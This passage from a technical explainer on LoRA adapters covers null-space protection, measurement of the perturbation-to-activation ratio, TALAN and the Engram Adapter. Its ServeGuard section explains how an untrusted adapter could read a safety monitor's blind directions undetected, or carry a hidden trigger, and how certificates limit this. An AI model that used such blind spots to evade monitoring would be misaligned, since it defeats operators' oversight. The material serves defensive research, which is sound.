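A LoRA first multiplies the input x by A, so its contribution depends on x only through r numbers, one for each row of A. The row space of A is the set of all linear combinations of its rows. Any input is the sum of a part inside the row space and a part perpendicular to it, and A turns the perpendicular part into zero. In the earlier example, A = (1, 0, 0, −1) and x = (3, 1, 1, 1). The part of x along A is (1, 0, 0, −1) and the rest is (2, 1, 1, 2). Multiplying by A gives 2 for the first part and 0 for the rest, so making the rest larger would not change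 the adapter's contribution.

With rank 16 and width 4,096, at least 4,080 independent input directions have no effect on the adapter's output. This alone doesn't show that a LoRA hardly affects inputs unrelated to its task. *LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) makes that argument for adapters that teach an image generator new characters, objects or styles. It states that a low-rank update has "a negligible effect on inputs lying outside its learned subspace", and that such inputs often come from outside the adapter's domain.

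The first half of the claim is true and even understated, because the effect at the adapted layer is exactly zero. The second half doesn't follow from the low rank, because an unrelated input almost never lies wholly outside the row space. If x points in a random direction, its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over all 4,096 dimensions, so 16/4,096 = 1/256 of it falls in the row space. The part of x in the row space is therefore about 1/16 as long as x. For an update with spectral norm 0.01 and an input of length 64, this lowers the limit on the added vector from 0.64 to about 0.04. The reduction is useful, but the limit is still above zero, and it rises with the rank. At rank 256, the part of a random input in the row space is about a quarter as long as the input.

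Unlike random vectors, real activations are concentrated in some directions. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-3B as it worked through mathematics problems. At the input to the first layer's attention matrices, 670 of the 2,048 directions held 99% of the energy, meaning the total squared length over all tokens. Later layers needed more directions, but in every layer they examined, the energy per direction fell by several orders of magnitude within the first few hundred. An adapter that reads one of the strongest directions may therefore receive a large part of nearly every input. If one direction carries a quarter of the squared length of most activations, a rank-one adapter that reads it receives half the length of those inputs, compared with about 1/64 for random inputs.

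Training makes such an overlap likely. Under ordinary gradient descent, each step changes every row of A by a weighted sum of the inputs the layer has just received, so the rows move towards directions found in the training texts' activations. A medical text has its own vocabulary, but it shares grammar, punctuation and common words with texts on other subjects, and its activations reflect those too.

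The measurements in *LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou and colleagues) support a weaker claim, that the outputs of adapted and base models are more alike on prompts from outside the adapter's domain than on prompts from inside it. This difference is all their method needs, because it combines several adapters by giving more weight to those that diverge more from the base model. But they report that the style of the images still changed on out-of-domain prompts. *DriftScope* (2026) compares adapted and base image models more broadly, using the same 10,000 general prompts and the same starting noise for both. The adapted models covered several kinds of adaptation, and in most of them the drift scores of individual concepts clustered near 0 and near 1. A high average similarity can therefore hide systematic shifts in some concepts, because others have hardly moved.

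### Making the adapter ignore chosen inputs

An engineer who wants an adapter to ignore certain inputs has to build this in. The usual way is to run those inputs through the base model, record the activations that reach the adapted layer, and stack them as the columns of a matrix K. The update ΔW, which for a LoRA is sBA, must then satisfy

ΔW K = 0

This holds if every row of A is perpendicular to every column of K. The vectors perpendicular to every column of K form its left null space.

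Take a layer of width 3 and two protected activations, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The only vectors perpendicular to both are the multiples of (1, 1, −1), so A must be one of these. If training proposes the row (3, 0, 0), projecting it onto the null space gives exactly (1, 1, −1). This row has the following effect on different inputs:

| Input to the layer | Number the adapter reads | Protection |
|---|---|---|
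| (1, 0, 1), in the sample | 0 | Exact |
| (3, 2, 5), a combination of the two sampled vectors | 0 | Exact |
| (1, 0, 0.9), close to a sampled vector | 0.1 | Approximate |
| (0, 0, 1), unlike the sample | −1 | None |

The method is useful because, as the second row of the table shows, the protection extends to every combination of the sampled activations, including those from inputs that nobody recorded. The third row shows the leak that can occur when K is only a sample of the inputs that the engineer cares about. The constraint doesn't limit the size of this leak. If training multiplies A by 100, the adapter reads 10 instead of 0.1 and still satisfies ΔW K = 0. A norm limit would cap the leak, so the two kinds of limit work well together.

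For large models, the standard procedure comes from knowledge editing, which changes facts by editing the weights directly. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) estimate K from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Decomposing a matrix with 100,000 columns would take a lot of computation, so they use KKᵀ, a square matrix no larger than the width of the layer. It has the same null space, because if a row v satisfies vKKᵀ = 0, then vKKᵀvᵀ, the squared length of vK, is also zero. They put the eigenvectors of KKᵀ whose eigenvalues are zero in a matrix Û and form the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying any update by P leaves the layer's outputs for K unchanged, since ΔW P K = 0.

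Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. A long text supplies thousands of tokens, and once K contains as many independent activations as the layer has dimensions, no null space remains and the adapter cannot learn anything. AlphaEdit therefore counts eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. Fang, Tzou and colleagues block the adapter from reading the strongest directions, which together hold 99% of the activations' squared length, and let it read the rest. The remaining 1% of the squared length corresponds to a tenth of the length (√0.01 = 0.1), so an adapter limited to these directions could still receive up to a tenth of the typical length of a protected activation. It would usually receive less, because it reads only a few of the permitted directions.

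The protection from this constraint also depends on the earlier layers staying unchanged. Suppose another adapter lower in the network changes the protected activation (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1.5). The row (1, 1, −1) then gives −0.5, although the weights still satisfy the equation for the K that the engineer recorded. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a defence against malicious retraining, avoids this problem by placing its second module after the layer with the null-space constraint, because a module before that layer would alter the activations used to compute the null space.

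If the constraint held exactly at every adapted matrix, the adapter would not change the model's output on the recorded texts. The first adapted layer would leave their activations unchanged, so the second would receive exactly the inputs in its own K, and the same would hold for each later layer. However, K would have to contain every token of each text, because attention mixes information between tokens. If the constraint is only approximate at one layer, every later layer receives activations that its K does not contain. In practice, the constraint therefore bounds the change at a layer only if that layer's inputs have not changed.

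### What null-space adapters preserve

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to general knowledge in *LoRA-Null*. They record activations for 256 questions from NQ Open, a set of factual questions, and at each layer take the r directions in which these activations are weakest. They then project the base weight matrix onto those directions, split the result into the starting values of B and A, and subtract the product BA from the frozen weights so that the layer's output is unchanged when training starts. One version trains both A and B, while the other freezes A so that the adapter reads only the chosen directions throughout training. Their theorem covers the second version, one layer at a time, and assumes that the layer receives the same input as before training.

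LLaMA-2-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on two sets of factual questions and on GSM8K. All the adapters in the table have rank 128.

| Version | TriviaQA (facts) | NQ Open (facts) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.51 | 18.83 | not given |
| LoRA | 45.95 | 1.16 | 42.99 |
| Random A, frozen | 45.00 | 3.13 | 35.63 |
| LoRA-Null, A trained | 50.02 | 7.98 | 44.43 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 51.01 | 9.78 | 39.65 |

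With A frozen in the approximate null space, the model kept far more of its factual knowledge than with LoRA. Raising the rank to 235, which matches LoRA's number of trained parameters, brought the GSM8K score to 44.95 with almost the same retention. The NQ Open score still fell by nearly half, even though the protected activations came from that dataset. The test counts only exact matches, so some of the loss may come from answers that the model now phrases differently. An operator who wants unchanged answers would count those as changes too.

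Freezing A may account for some of the benefit. When Tang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on programming, the model with a frozen random A scored 15.90 on NQ Open, against 12.77 with a frozen null-space A of the same rank. The random version also learned less, scoring 40.36 against 45.72 on the programming test HumanEval. It seems to have changed the model less in that experiment.

Null-Basis LoRA (Fang, Tzou and colleagues) protects reasoning that a model acquired through reinforcement learning. Its abbreviation, NB-LoRA, is also used for an unrelated norm-bounded method. The base model writes solutions to mathematics problems, and the method records the activations for all their tokens. It stores the approximate null directions of these activations as the columns of a fixed matrix N and sets A = CNᵀ. Training can change B and C freely while A stays within the permitted directions, so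 no step needs a separate projection.

The approximate null space is large enough for such an adapter. In the layers of Qwen2.5-3B that Fang, Tzou and colleagues examined, it averaged 702 of 2,048 directions at the input to the attention matrices. It shrank from 1,378 directions in the first layer to 393 in layer 30, which is still much larger than a typical LoRA rank. For most layers, the estimated null space changed little once the sample exceeded about 512 examples. This makes the estimate reliable for problems like those in the sample, but does not show whether it holds for other subjects. Fang, Tzou and colleagues report that, in tests on two small Qwen models, the adapters learned new tasks as well as standard LoRA did, while reasoning accuracy stayed near its earlier level, including on reasoning tests that had not contributed to K.

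The same construction can protect refusals. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) build the projection from harmful prompts, so that training on a harmless task disturbs the model's response to them as little as possible. They also start the adapter from the parts of the base weights that matter least for those prompts. Llama-2-7B-Chat trained this way on GSM8K had an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% for the best earlier method they tested. An operator worried about refusals would want to choose K this way, though harmful requests phrased very differently from the sample may produce activations outside K's span.

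*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) independently tested how far null-space protection extends. It confirmed the original results with 2,000 edited facts in Llama3-8B. The model adopted 99% of the new facts, but its score for preserving closely related facts fell from 89.48 to 68.96. On a second benchmark, whose control questions were unrelated to the edits, the corresponding score stayed at about 32. After 5,000 edits, the score for related facts was down to 49.49. Suresh and Hariharan conclude that the guarantee is local to the sample used to compute the null space. The method also largely failed on Gemma-2, possibly because that model applies an extra rescaling to its feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream. These edits are not adapters, but they rely on the same equation, so protection is probably weakest for inputs that resemble an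 adapter's training data but fall outside its task.

Some methods with similar names use the weights, not recorded activations, to decide which directions to protect. *OPLoRA* (2025) keeps the update ΔW away from the 16 or 128 strongest singular directions of the base matrix W₀. *Null-LoRA* (2025) requires W₀ᵀΔW = 0, so whatever the adapter adds is perpendicular to everything the base matrix can output. The adapter can still add something on every input. *CSULoRA* (2026), a successor to Safe LoRA, rewrites a finished adapter without further training. It subtracts the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and uses the main directions of the difference as a proxy for what safety depends on. These methods don't need a sample of protected inputs, but they cannot guarantee that any particular input is unaffected.

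### ServeGuard: reading only what a monitor can see

A null-space constraint lists directions that the adapter must not read, based on a sample of inputs. ServeGuard (Dahlem and Vieira, September 2026) instead lists the directions that the adapter may read. It calculates them from the base model's public weights, so the limit does not depend on any sample.

The adapter may read only the directions that a safety monitor can detect. Many monitors first apply a fixed matrix M to the activation x and then analyse the result Mx, for example with a classifier. If Mv is zero for some vector v, adding v to an activation does not change the monitor's output, whatever analysis follows. These vectors form the monitor's blind subspace. Without this limit, an adapter from an untrusted publisher could respond to signals in that subspace, which the monitor would not detect.

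Inspecting the adapter's weights doesn't show whether it does so. The monitor that Dahlem and Vieira built from one attention head of GPT-2 is blind to 640 of the 768 directions. An honestly trained LoRA had 88% of its norm in the blind subspace, and a random one had 91%. Almost any low-rank adapter reads mostly blind directions because there are so many of them.

ServeGuard instead requires the publisher to build the read factor A as

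A = CM

where C is a matrix that the publisher trains. The adapter then adds BAx = BCMx, so it receives the input only after M has removed everything the monitor cannot see. In a layer of width 3, let M pass on the first two numbers and drop the third. If C = (2, −1), then A = (2, −1, 0). The inputs (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −900) both give 5, and the adapter adds the same vector for both. This holds for every possible B. Conversely, any low-rank update that ignores the blind subspace can be written in this form, so the rule excludes no permitted update.

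This is a certified bound. At the adapted layer, the adapter's response to any vector in the blind subspace is exactly zero. Unlike null-space protection, the guarantee still holds when earlier layers change, because it covers every activation the layer might receive.

A publisher may want to keep A secret, so Dahlem and Vieira use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. It works as follows:

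1. The publisher computes a cryptographic fingerprint of A and C, mixed with a secret random number. The fingerprint reveals neither matrix, and in practice the publisher cannot later find other matrices that match it.
2. The fingerprint determines ten test vectors, so the publisher cannot choose A and C to suit tests that are already known.
3. For each test vector t, the publisher proves that (A − CM)t = 0. The verifier calculates Mt independently from the public base model, which prevents the publisher from substituting a different monitor.

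If A differs from CM anywhere, the probability that a random test vector fails to detect the difference is at most about 1 in 8,000. The probability that all ten vectors fail to detect it is about 2⁻¹³⁰. The calculation uses whole numbers of limited size, so the proof does not have to allow for rounding.

The measured costs for GPT-2 are low for a cryptographic proof about a neural network:

| What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size |
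|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, without the fingerprint | 6.4 s | 96 ms | 5.5 KB |
| One layer, with the fingerprint | 48 s | 347 ms | 6.0 KB |
| All 12 layers, with the fingerprint | 555 s | 4.1 s | 70 KB |

The publisher proves each adapter once. The restriction adds no time to a request because the finished adapter is an ordinary LoRA. The secrecy applies to outside parties such as a regulator. An operator needs A to serve the adapter and also receives C, so the operator can check A = CM directly. This check takes 31 milliseconds per layer, and confirming at loading that the matrices match the fingerprint takes another 1.2 seconds per layer.

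The restriction hardly affected what the adapters learned. Dahlem and Vieira trained adapters on the value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which determine what information attention passes on. When the monitor had access to only a quarter of the directions, the adapters still achieved 98–99% as much improvement as unrestricted ones on both instruction-following tasks. The study covered only one small model and fairly modest adaptations, so the restriction may reduce performance more on harder tasks.

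The same result held when the monitor's directions were random, so a good task score is not evidence that the monitor detects anything relevant. The monitors differed in how strongly the base model itself responds to directions they cannot detect, a response that the certificate leaves unchanged. At the quarter-width setting, the base model's strongest response to such a direction was 89% of its overall maximum with the random monitor, 43% with a monitor built from an attention head and extended, and zero with a monitor designed around the directions that the value matrix reads.

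The certificate's guarantees hold only relative to the declared monitor. Dahlem and Vieira assume, but do not prove, that this monitor covers the directions that matter for safety. An adapter can meet the requirement and still respond to a hidden trigger in the directions the monitor covers, so the certificate does not replace tests of the adapter's behaviour. The declared monitor must also be running, since a certificate for an extended monitor guarantees nothing about a simpler one that covers fewer directions.

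The proof works layer by layer, and the implementation covers only the value matrices. If a publisher adapts other matrices or leaves some layers uncertified, those parts remain unrestricted. The operator must also make sure the software runs exactly the matrices that passed the check, since converting them to another number format can introduce small deviations from A = CM.

Dahlem and Vieira state that the certificate does not establish safe behaviour. It also does not limit how much the adapter changes the model on ordinary inputs. Nearly all of these inputs have some component that the monitor can read, and for those that do, B and C can make the added vector arbitrarily long. An operator who installs a certified adapter therefore still needs a norm limit or a clip.

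## Measuring the perturbation and following it through later layers

A norm limit or a clip caps how much an adapter can add to an activation. The amount it actually adds depends on the text the model is processing, so an engineer has to measure it.

### The perturbation-to-activation ratio

As in the formula for the clip, h is the activation at one site for one token, and d is the vector that the adapter is about to add to it, including any scale or gate. The perturbation-to-activation ratio for that token is

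‖d‖ / ‖h‖

The choice of site affects the result. A LoRA on a query matrix changes the query vector, which attention uses to decide which tokens to read. The query vector never enters the residual stream, so the natural denominator is the length of the base term Wx. A LoRA on the attention output matrix does write to the residual stream, so the engineer could divide by the length of the attention output or of the whole residual vector. If these lengths are 8 and 100, an added vector of length 0.64 gives a ratio of 8% or 0.64%.

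Normalisation also changes the relative size of the perturbation. It would rescale a residual vector of length 100 and width 4,096 to length 64, so the same added vector would measure 1% of the residual's length instead of 0.64%. For an adapter that writes to the residual stream, the length before normalisation is the better denominator because the added vector joins the stream at that scale.

Normalisation also removes part of the perturbation. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) shows that dividing a vector by its root mean square cancels any small change along the vector's own direction. For example, the vector h = (3, 4) has length 5. Adding (0.3, 0.4), which is 10% as long as h, leaves the direction unchanged, so the next part of the network receives the same normalised input as before. Adding (−0.4, 0.3), which is also 10% as long, turns the vector by about 6 degrees,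 and normalisation does not undo that. The change in length still affects later layers, because the residual stream carries it forward and later additions are then smaller relative to the stream.

### Taking the measurement

A basic measurement has four steps:

1. Choose some texts from the adapter's task and others from outside it, and keep the two groups separate. Fix every token in advance, because two models that write their own replies soon produce different texts.
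2. Run the adapted model and record the lengths of h and d for every token at every adapted site. Leave out padding tokens, whose only purpose is to make the texts in a batch equally long.
3. For each site, calculate the mean, the 95th percentile and the maximum of the ratio. Do this over all tokens, then again over only the tokens where the adapter is active.
4. Run the base model on the same tokens. At each layer, divide the length of the difference between the two models' activations by the length of the base model's activation. This relative difference includes the adapter's indirect effects, which the ratio omits.

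Rounding can erase very small additions. In the 16-bit format that Jaca and colleagues used, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0001 to 0.75 changes nothing. Also recording the activation after the addition shows what the adapter actually changed.

The third step requires several statistics because a mean over mostly inactive tokens can hide large values. Suppose a gated adapter processes 1,000 tokens. It adds nothing on 960 of them, and its ratio is 0.5% on 30 and 6.5% on the other 10.

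| Statistic | All 1,000 tokens | The 40 active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08% | 2% |
| 95th percentile | 0% | 6.5% |
| Maximum | 6.5% | 6.5% |

This adapter's mean and 95th percentile over all tokens are close to zero, but the ten tokens with a ratio of 6.5% may include the one just before the answer. The average of about 0.08% that Hou and Wang report also includes many inactive tokens, and over active tokens alone it was about 0.28%. The maximum helps to find tokens with large ratios, but it tends to rise as the sample grows. An upper limit that holds for every input requires a proof or a runtime clip.

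Pooling measurements across layers can also mislead, because residual vectors grow longer with depth, roughly exponentially according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). An added vector of length 0.5 is 5% as long as an early residual vector of length 10, but only 0.1% as long as a late one of length 500. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which injects test vectors into OLMo 3 32B, corrects for this by scaling each vector to the typical residual length at the chosen layer, so that a given strength setting produces about the same ratio of added length to residual length at every depth.

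### How perturbations add up

The ratio at a site covers only what the adapter adds there. Let e be the difference between the adapted and base models' residual vectors before a layer, and let f be everything the layer normally adds to the stream. If an adapter writes a vector d to the stream after that layer, the new difference is

e′ = e + [f(h + e) − f(h)] + d

The first term is the old difference, which the stream carries forward. The term in brackets is the layer's reaction to that difference, which may enlarge it, turn it or partly cancel it. (For simplicity, the formula follows one token and ignores changes at the others.)

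In the earlier example, 36 layers with a ratio of 0.5% each gave a total of 18%, assuming that every vector pointed the same way and that later layers neither enlarged nor shrank the difference. The same ratios can give other totals. If the directions are unrelated, the total is only about 3%, because perpendicular vectors add like the sides of a right triangle. If the vectors are aligned and each layer enlarges the incoming difference by 2%, the total rises to about 26%. If each layer shrinks it by 2% instead, the total is about 13%.

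Perturbations also spread between tokens. At each layer, attention computes a key and a value from every token's vector, and the software caches them for use with later tokens. The keys help determine how much attention each earlier token receives, and the values are what attention passes on. If the adapter changes an early token, the cached keys and values from the layers after that site change too, and attention uses them at every later token. A token's activation can therefore change even if its ratio is zero at every site.

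Jaca and colleagues separate attention's effect on a perturbation into two parts. With the attention weights held fixed, attention averages the changed values. Shifting the value of one token with 1% of the weight moves the average by 1% of that shift, but shifting all the values by the same vector moves it by the full shift, however many tokens there are. The second part comes from changes in the weights, since changed queries and keys can direct attention to different tokens, which can enlarge a perturbation even when the averaging cannot.

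The cache also matters when an operator switches an adapter off halfway through a conversation. The stored keys and values still come from the adapted model, so the next reply will match the base model's only if the server recomputes them.

### TALAN: a small side path beside a large LoRA

TALAN, from Meta, shows how hard it is to judge an adapter by the size of what it adds. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TALAN*, insert a side path at one point in the residual stream and train it together with a LoRA, or with DoRA, a variant that adjusts the length and direction of the weights separately. The side path works as follows:

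1. It summarises the text in a few vectors called slots. A softmax divides each token among the slots, and each slot takes the weighted average of its tokens' vectors. Three of the four main models used two slots and the fourth used six.
2. A mixer turns the slots back into one vector per token. In most of the selected versions, the mixer is an attention module through which each token reads the slots. The resulting vectors form a matrix H.
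3. The side path adds these vectors to the residual vectors X, giving either X + αH, with a trained scale α, or X + g ⊙ H, where a learned gate g multiplies each entry separately.

For the version with the scale α, Zhang and colleagues give the bound

‖αH‖ ≤ α ‖W‖ ‖X‖

where ‖W‖ is the mixer's operator norm, another name for the spectral norm, and the other two norms are Frobenius norms over all the tokens. If α is 0.008 and the mixer's norm is 2, the added matrix is at most 1.6% as large as the activations.

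This bound covers the text as a whole, so it allows much larger changes to single tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose vectors have equal length, the whole allowance could go to one token, giving it a ratio of about 51% (1.6% times the square root of 1,000). The formula also treats the mixer as a single matrix, but the actual mixers contain softmax attention or a small neural network, so a certified bound would need a fuller calculation. All four selected versions use a gate, for which Zhang and colleagues mention similar bounds without writing them out.

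They report that the LoRA's update was 80 to 1,700 times as large as TALAN's, but this comparison doesn't measure either one in normal operation. It used random Gaussian vectors as input instead of text, and it summed the LoRA's updates to the query matrices of every layer. In the running model, each update acts on a different input and changes that layer's queries, whereas TALAN writes to the residual stream. For a width of 4,096, the random vectors had a length of about 205, while a LoRA normally reads vectors that normalisation has scaled to a length of about 64, ignoring the normalisation's learned weights.

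The two updates were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine near zero. Unrelated random vectors of width 4,096 also have cosines that average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.016, close to the 0.017 measured on Qwen3-8B. The result is therefore little evidence of any special relationship between the two updates, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the design.

These measurements also show that an update's size is a poor indicator of its usefulness. On Qwen3-8B, the LoRA's update was 81 times as large as TALAN's in the selected configuration and 83 times as large in one that did worse.

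To follow the effect through the network, Zhang and colleagues compared a model with TALAN and a LoRA against a model with only a LoRA. The relative difference first became visible at the layer where they inserted TALAN, then grew through all later layers. This happened on all four models and all four benchmarks, and for each model the curve had nearly the same shape on every benchmark.

The published curves compare two separately trained models, so they do not show how much of the growth comes from the side path. The models' LoRAs differ, and each later layer can add a new difference. Switching TALAN off in the finished model would isolate its direct contribution. Zhang and colleagues describe this control, but the published curves do not use it.

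### How strong the accuracy gains are

The selected TALAN configurations raised average accuracy by 1.41 percentage points over LoRA alone and by 1.85 points over DoRA alone. None of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark got worse when TALAN was added to LoRA, and 13 of the 16 improved when it was added to DoRA.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gain over LoRA | Gain over DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 3.54 | 3.16 |
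| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 500 | 1.15 | 3.60 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 500 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Nearly two thirds of the average gain over LoRA comes from GPQA, where each question is worth half a percentage point. The largest gain, 8.08 points on Qwen3-8B, amounts to 16 questions, but the paper's significance tests put this net gain at 17 questions in one case and 13 in another. Qwen3-8B with only a LoRA scored 23.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing on this four-choice test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that the scoring software could read more easily, rather than from better science.

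Selection also makes the gains look larger. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,590 configurations across the four models and chose the headline versions using the same benchmarks on which they reported the gains. Only 185 configurations (7.1%) showed no loss on any benchmark. They acknowledge that the result describes selected versions. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the average gain was 0.50 points over LoRA in 55 paired runs and 0.47 points over DoRA in 41. These averages are better estimates of what an engineer should expect from TALAN.

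In one of the four models, the side path kept its random starting weights throughout training, and the LoRA adapted to them. The score was still 1.04 points higher than with LoRA alone, so not every gain requires a perturbation that has learned something about the task.

Many answers can change even when the average gain is small. Across the 16 combinations, 591 questions were right only with TALAN and 429 only without it. Together, these are about 10% of roughly 10,000 answers, though separate training probably also caused some of these changes.

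### Perturbations that fade

The differences in the TALAN experiment grew with depth, but other experiments have found perturbations that shrink. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected vectors for concepts such as "origami" and "betrayal" into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it read a sentence. They compared the residual stream at later layers with that of an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, moved back towards 1. The part of the difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially.

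The injection nevertheless influenced the answer. In one test, the model had to identify which of five sentences had received the vector, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 increased their attention most for the correct sentence. Hahami and colleagues converted the last token's vector into an answer at successive layers, and accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Attention had passed information about the perturbation to the last token. That information became more useful for the answer in later layers, even as the injected component faded.

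Injections at late layers had much less effect on such tests. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the fading and to the small number of layers left after a late injection. But they used the same absolute strengths at every depth. If residual vectors in this model also grow longer with depth, late injections were smaller relative to the residual vectors than early ones were, which may explain part of the result.

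Jaca and colleagues made small random changes to a token's starting vector in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The resulting difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. They found qualitatively the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

### Why direction matters

Perturbations of equal size can have very different effects depending on their direction. Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B compared random directions with contrastive ones, such as the difference between the average activations for English prompts and for their Mandarin translations. The experimenters turned an early activation towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. Small turns in random directions had almost no effect, while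 the contrastive directions produced a response at much smaller angles. The KL divergence of the output showed the same pattern.

Most of these perturbations had far larger ratios than those reported for adapters. In Qwen3-1.7B, the response to the Mandarin direction peaked when the activation was turned by about 20 degrees, a ratio of about 35%. A ratio of 1% turns the activation by less than 0.6 degrees. The experiments therefore support a general dependence on direction, but they do not show how large it is for perturbations as small as a typical adapter's.

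Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. For each layer they calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input change its output, and multiplied these matrices to follow a perturbation to the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about seven of the 4,096 directions effectively survive from the first layer to the last. This bottleneck is largely a product of training, since in another model, OLMo 3 7B, the number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after.

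A simplified calculation shows how much direction could matter. If seven directions pass through Llama equally well and all the others disappear, then a random vector has about 4% of its length in those seven, by the same reasoning as for a LoRA's row space. A vector of the same size that lies wholly within them would have about 24 times the effect. About 436 directions pass through the last layer alone, which gives a factor of about three. Direction should therefore matter more for an adapter in an early layer.

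An adapter's vectors are unlikely to behave like random ones, because training strengthens whatever additions change the output in the desired way. Tests with random noise of the same size may therefore underestimate an adapter's effect.

### Reconciling growth with fading

Part of the disagreement arises because Hahami and colleagues followed the component of the difference along the injected vector, while Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the whole difference. If a layer doubles a perturbation's length and turns it by 80 degrees, the component along the original direction falls to about 35% of its earlier size. Fernando and Guitchounts found that early layers do turn perturbations strongly, so a shrinking component along one direction does not prove that the whole difference is shrinking.

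The cosine can also recover because the residual vector grows. Suppose a perturbation keeps a length of 0.5 while the residual vector grows from 10 to 500. The two runs then end up pointing in almost the same direction, even though no layer has removed any of the perturbation. This dilution cannot explain the growth in the TALAN curves, because they are already divided by the activation's length. That growth could come from the direction TALAN writes in, from the separately trained LoRAs, or from both.

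To separate these explanations, an experimenter could run the model on the same tokens with and without a single finished adapter, and record the full difference in activations at every layer and token. Repeating this with random vectors of the same length, added at the same sites, would show how much the direction of the adapter's change contributes.

### What the ratio is good for

The ratio works best for comparing different strengths of the same adapter on the same texts. In experiments by Jaca and colleagues, the difference in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial perturbation, as long as the perturbation was small but above rounding error. Halving a small adapter's scale should therefore roughly halve the difference it causes there, because the perturbation's direction barely changes. The ratio also helps an engineer find the tokens and layers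 where a gate opens on out-of-domain text, choose the threshold for a clip, and notice when a new software version makes the adapter act more strongly.

The ratio is a poor basis for ranking different adapters, or the same adapter at different depths, because perturbations with the same ratio can have different effects. These experiments don't support a general rule such as "anything below 1% is harmless". To learn how the adapter affects the model's answers, an engineer has to compare the model's outputs with and without the adapter.

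## Small residuals that change many predictions

Hou and Wang made this comparison for the Engram Adapter, using questions outside the adapter's task. On the test mentioned earlier, where the perturbation averaged about 0.08% of the hidden state's norm, the adapter changed more than 300 answers, but accuracy moved by only 0.05 percentage points.

### How the Engram Adapter works

The adapter responds to short runs of tokens, called n-grams, that also occurred in its training texts. At each position it looks up three of them: the last two tokens, the last three tokens, and the three tokens that end one position earlier. It then computes its addition as follows:

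1. Four hash functions turn each n-gram into four row numbers, one for each of four tables. A hash function is a fixed rule that maps any input to a number in a limited range, so different n-grams sometimes get the same row. The three kinds of n-gram need twelve tables in all, each with 90,007 rows of 128 numbers.
2. Every row has an occupancy flag, which changes from 0 to 1 when an n-gram in the training texts first uses that row. If all four rows for an n-gram have a flag of 1, the adapter keeps their contents. Otherwise it replaces all four with zeros. This rule is called the occupancy mask.
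3. A trained matrix turns the contents of the twelve rows into the vector mem.
4. A sigmoid gate computes g from the same rows, mem and the hidden state.
5. The adapter adds 0.2 · g · mem to the hidden state just before the attention part of layers 1, 3, 7 and 15. These layers share the tables, but each has its own matrix and gate.

Hou and Wang trained one adapter on 1,000 examples from AG-News, which asks for the category of a news article, and another on 1,000 examples from MedMCQA, a set of four-choice medical exam questions. On Qwen3-4B, the news adapter raised news accuracy from 85.14% to 87.93%, and the medical adapter raised medical accuracy from 53.65% to 55.79%. A rank-32 LoRA trained on the same data scored higher, with 90.15% on news and 57.10% on medical questions.

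The Engram Adapter's advantage over LoRA is on tasks it wasn't trained for. After training on 10,000 news examples, Qwen3-8B with the Engram Adapter averaged 72.53% on 12 legal tasks, against 71.91% for the base model. With a rank-64 LoRA, the average fell to 44.67%. Lowering the LoRA's learning rate until it matched the Engram Adapter on news raised its legal average only to 61.08%.

### From active tokens to changed answers

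Hou and Wang ran each of the two Qwen3-4B adapters on the other adapter's test to see how it affects inputs outside its task. In the table, "ratio" means the perturbation-to-activation ratio, and a token is active if at least one of its n-grams passes the occupancy mask.

| Measurement | News adapter, medical questions | Medical adapter, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 4,183 | 7,600 |
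| Active tokens | 28.26% | 26.28% |
| Mean ratio, all tokens | 0.078% | 0.076% |
| Mean ratio, active tokens | 0.275% | 0.290% |
| 95th percentile of the ratio, active tokens | 1.124% | 1.233% |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.088 nats | 0.040 nats |
| 95th percentile of the KL divergence | 0.406 nats | 0.091 nats |
| Changed predictions | 7.55% | 2.16% |
| Negative flips | 3.80% | 0.36% |
| Positive flips | 3.75% | 1.79% |
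| Accuracy, base model | 53.65% | 85.14% |
| Accuracy, adapted model | 53.60% | 86.57% |

On the medical test, the adapter turned 159 right answers into wrong ones and 157 wrong answers into right ones. That is 316 questions, or 7.55% of the test, with two fewer correct answers overall. These figures come from a single training run for each adapter, and some of the changes may be numerical noise that would also appear between two runs of the base model.

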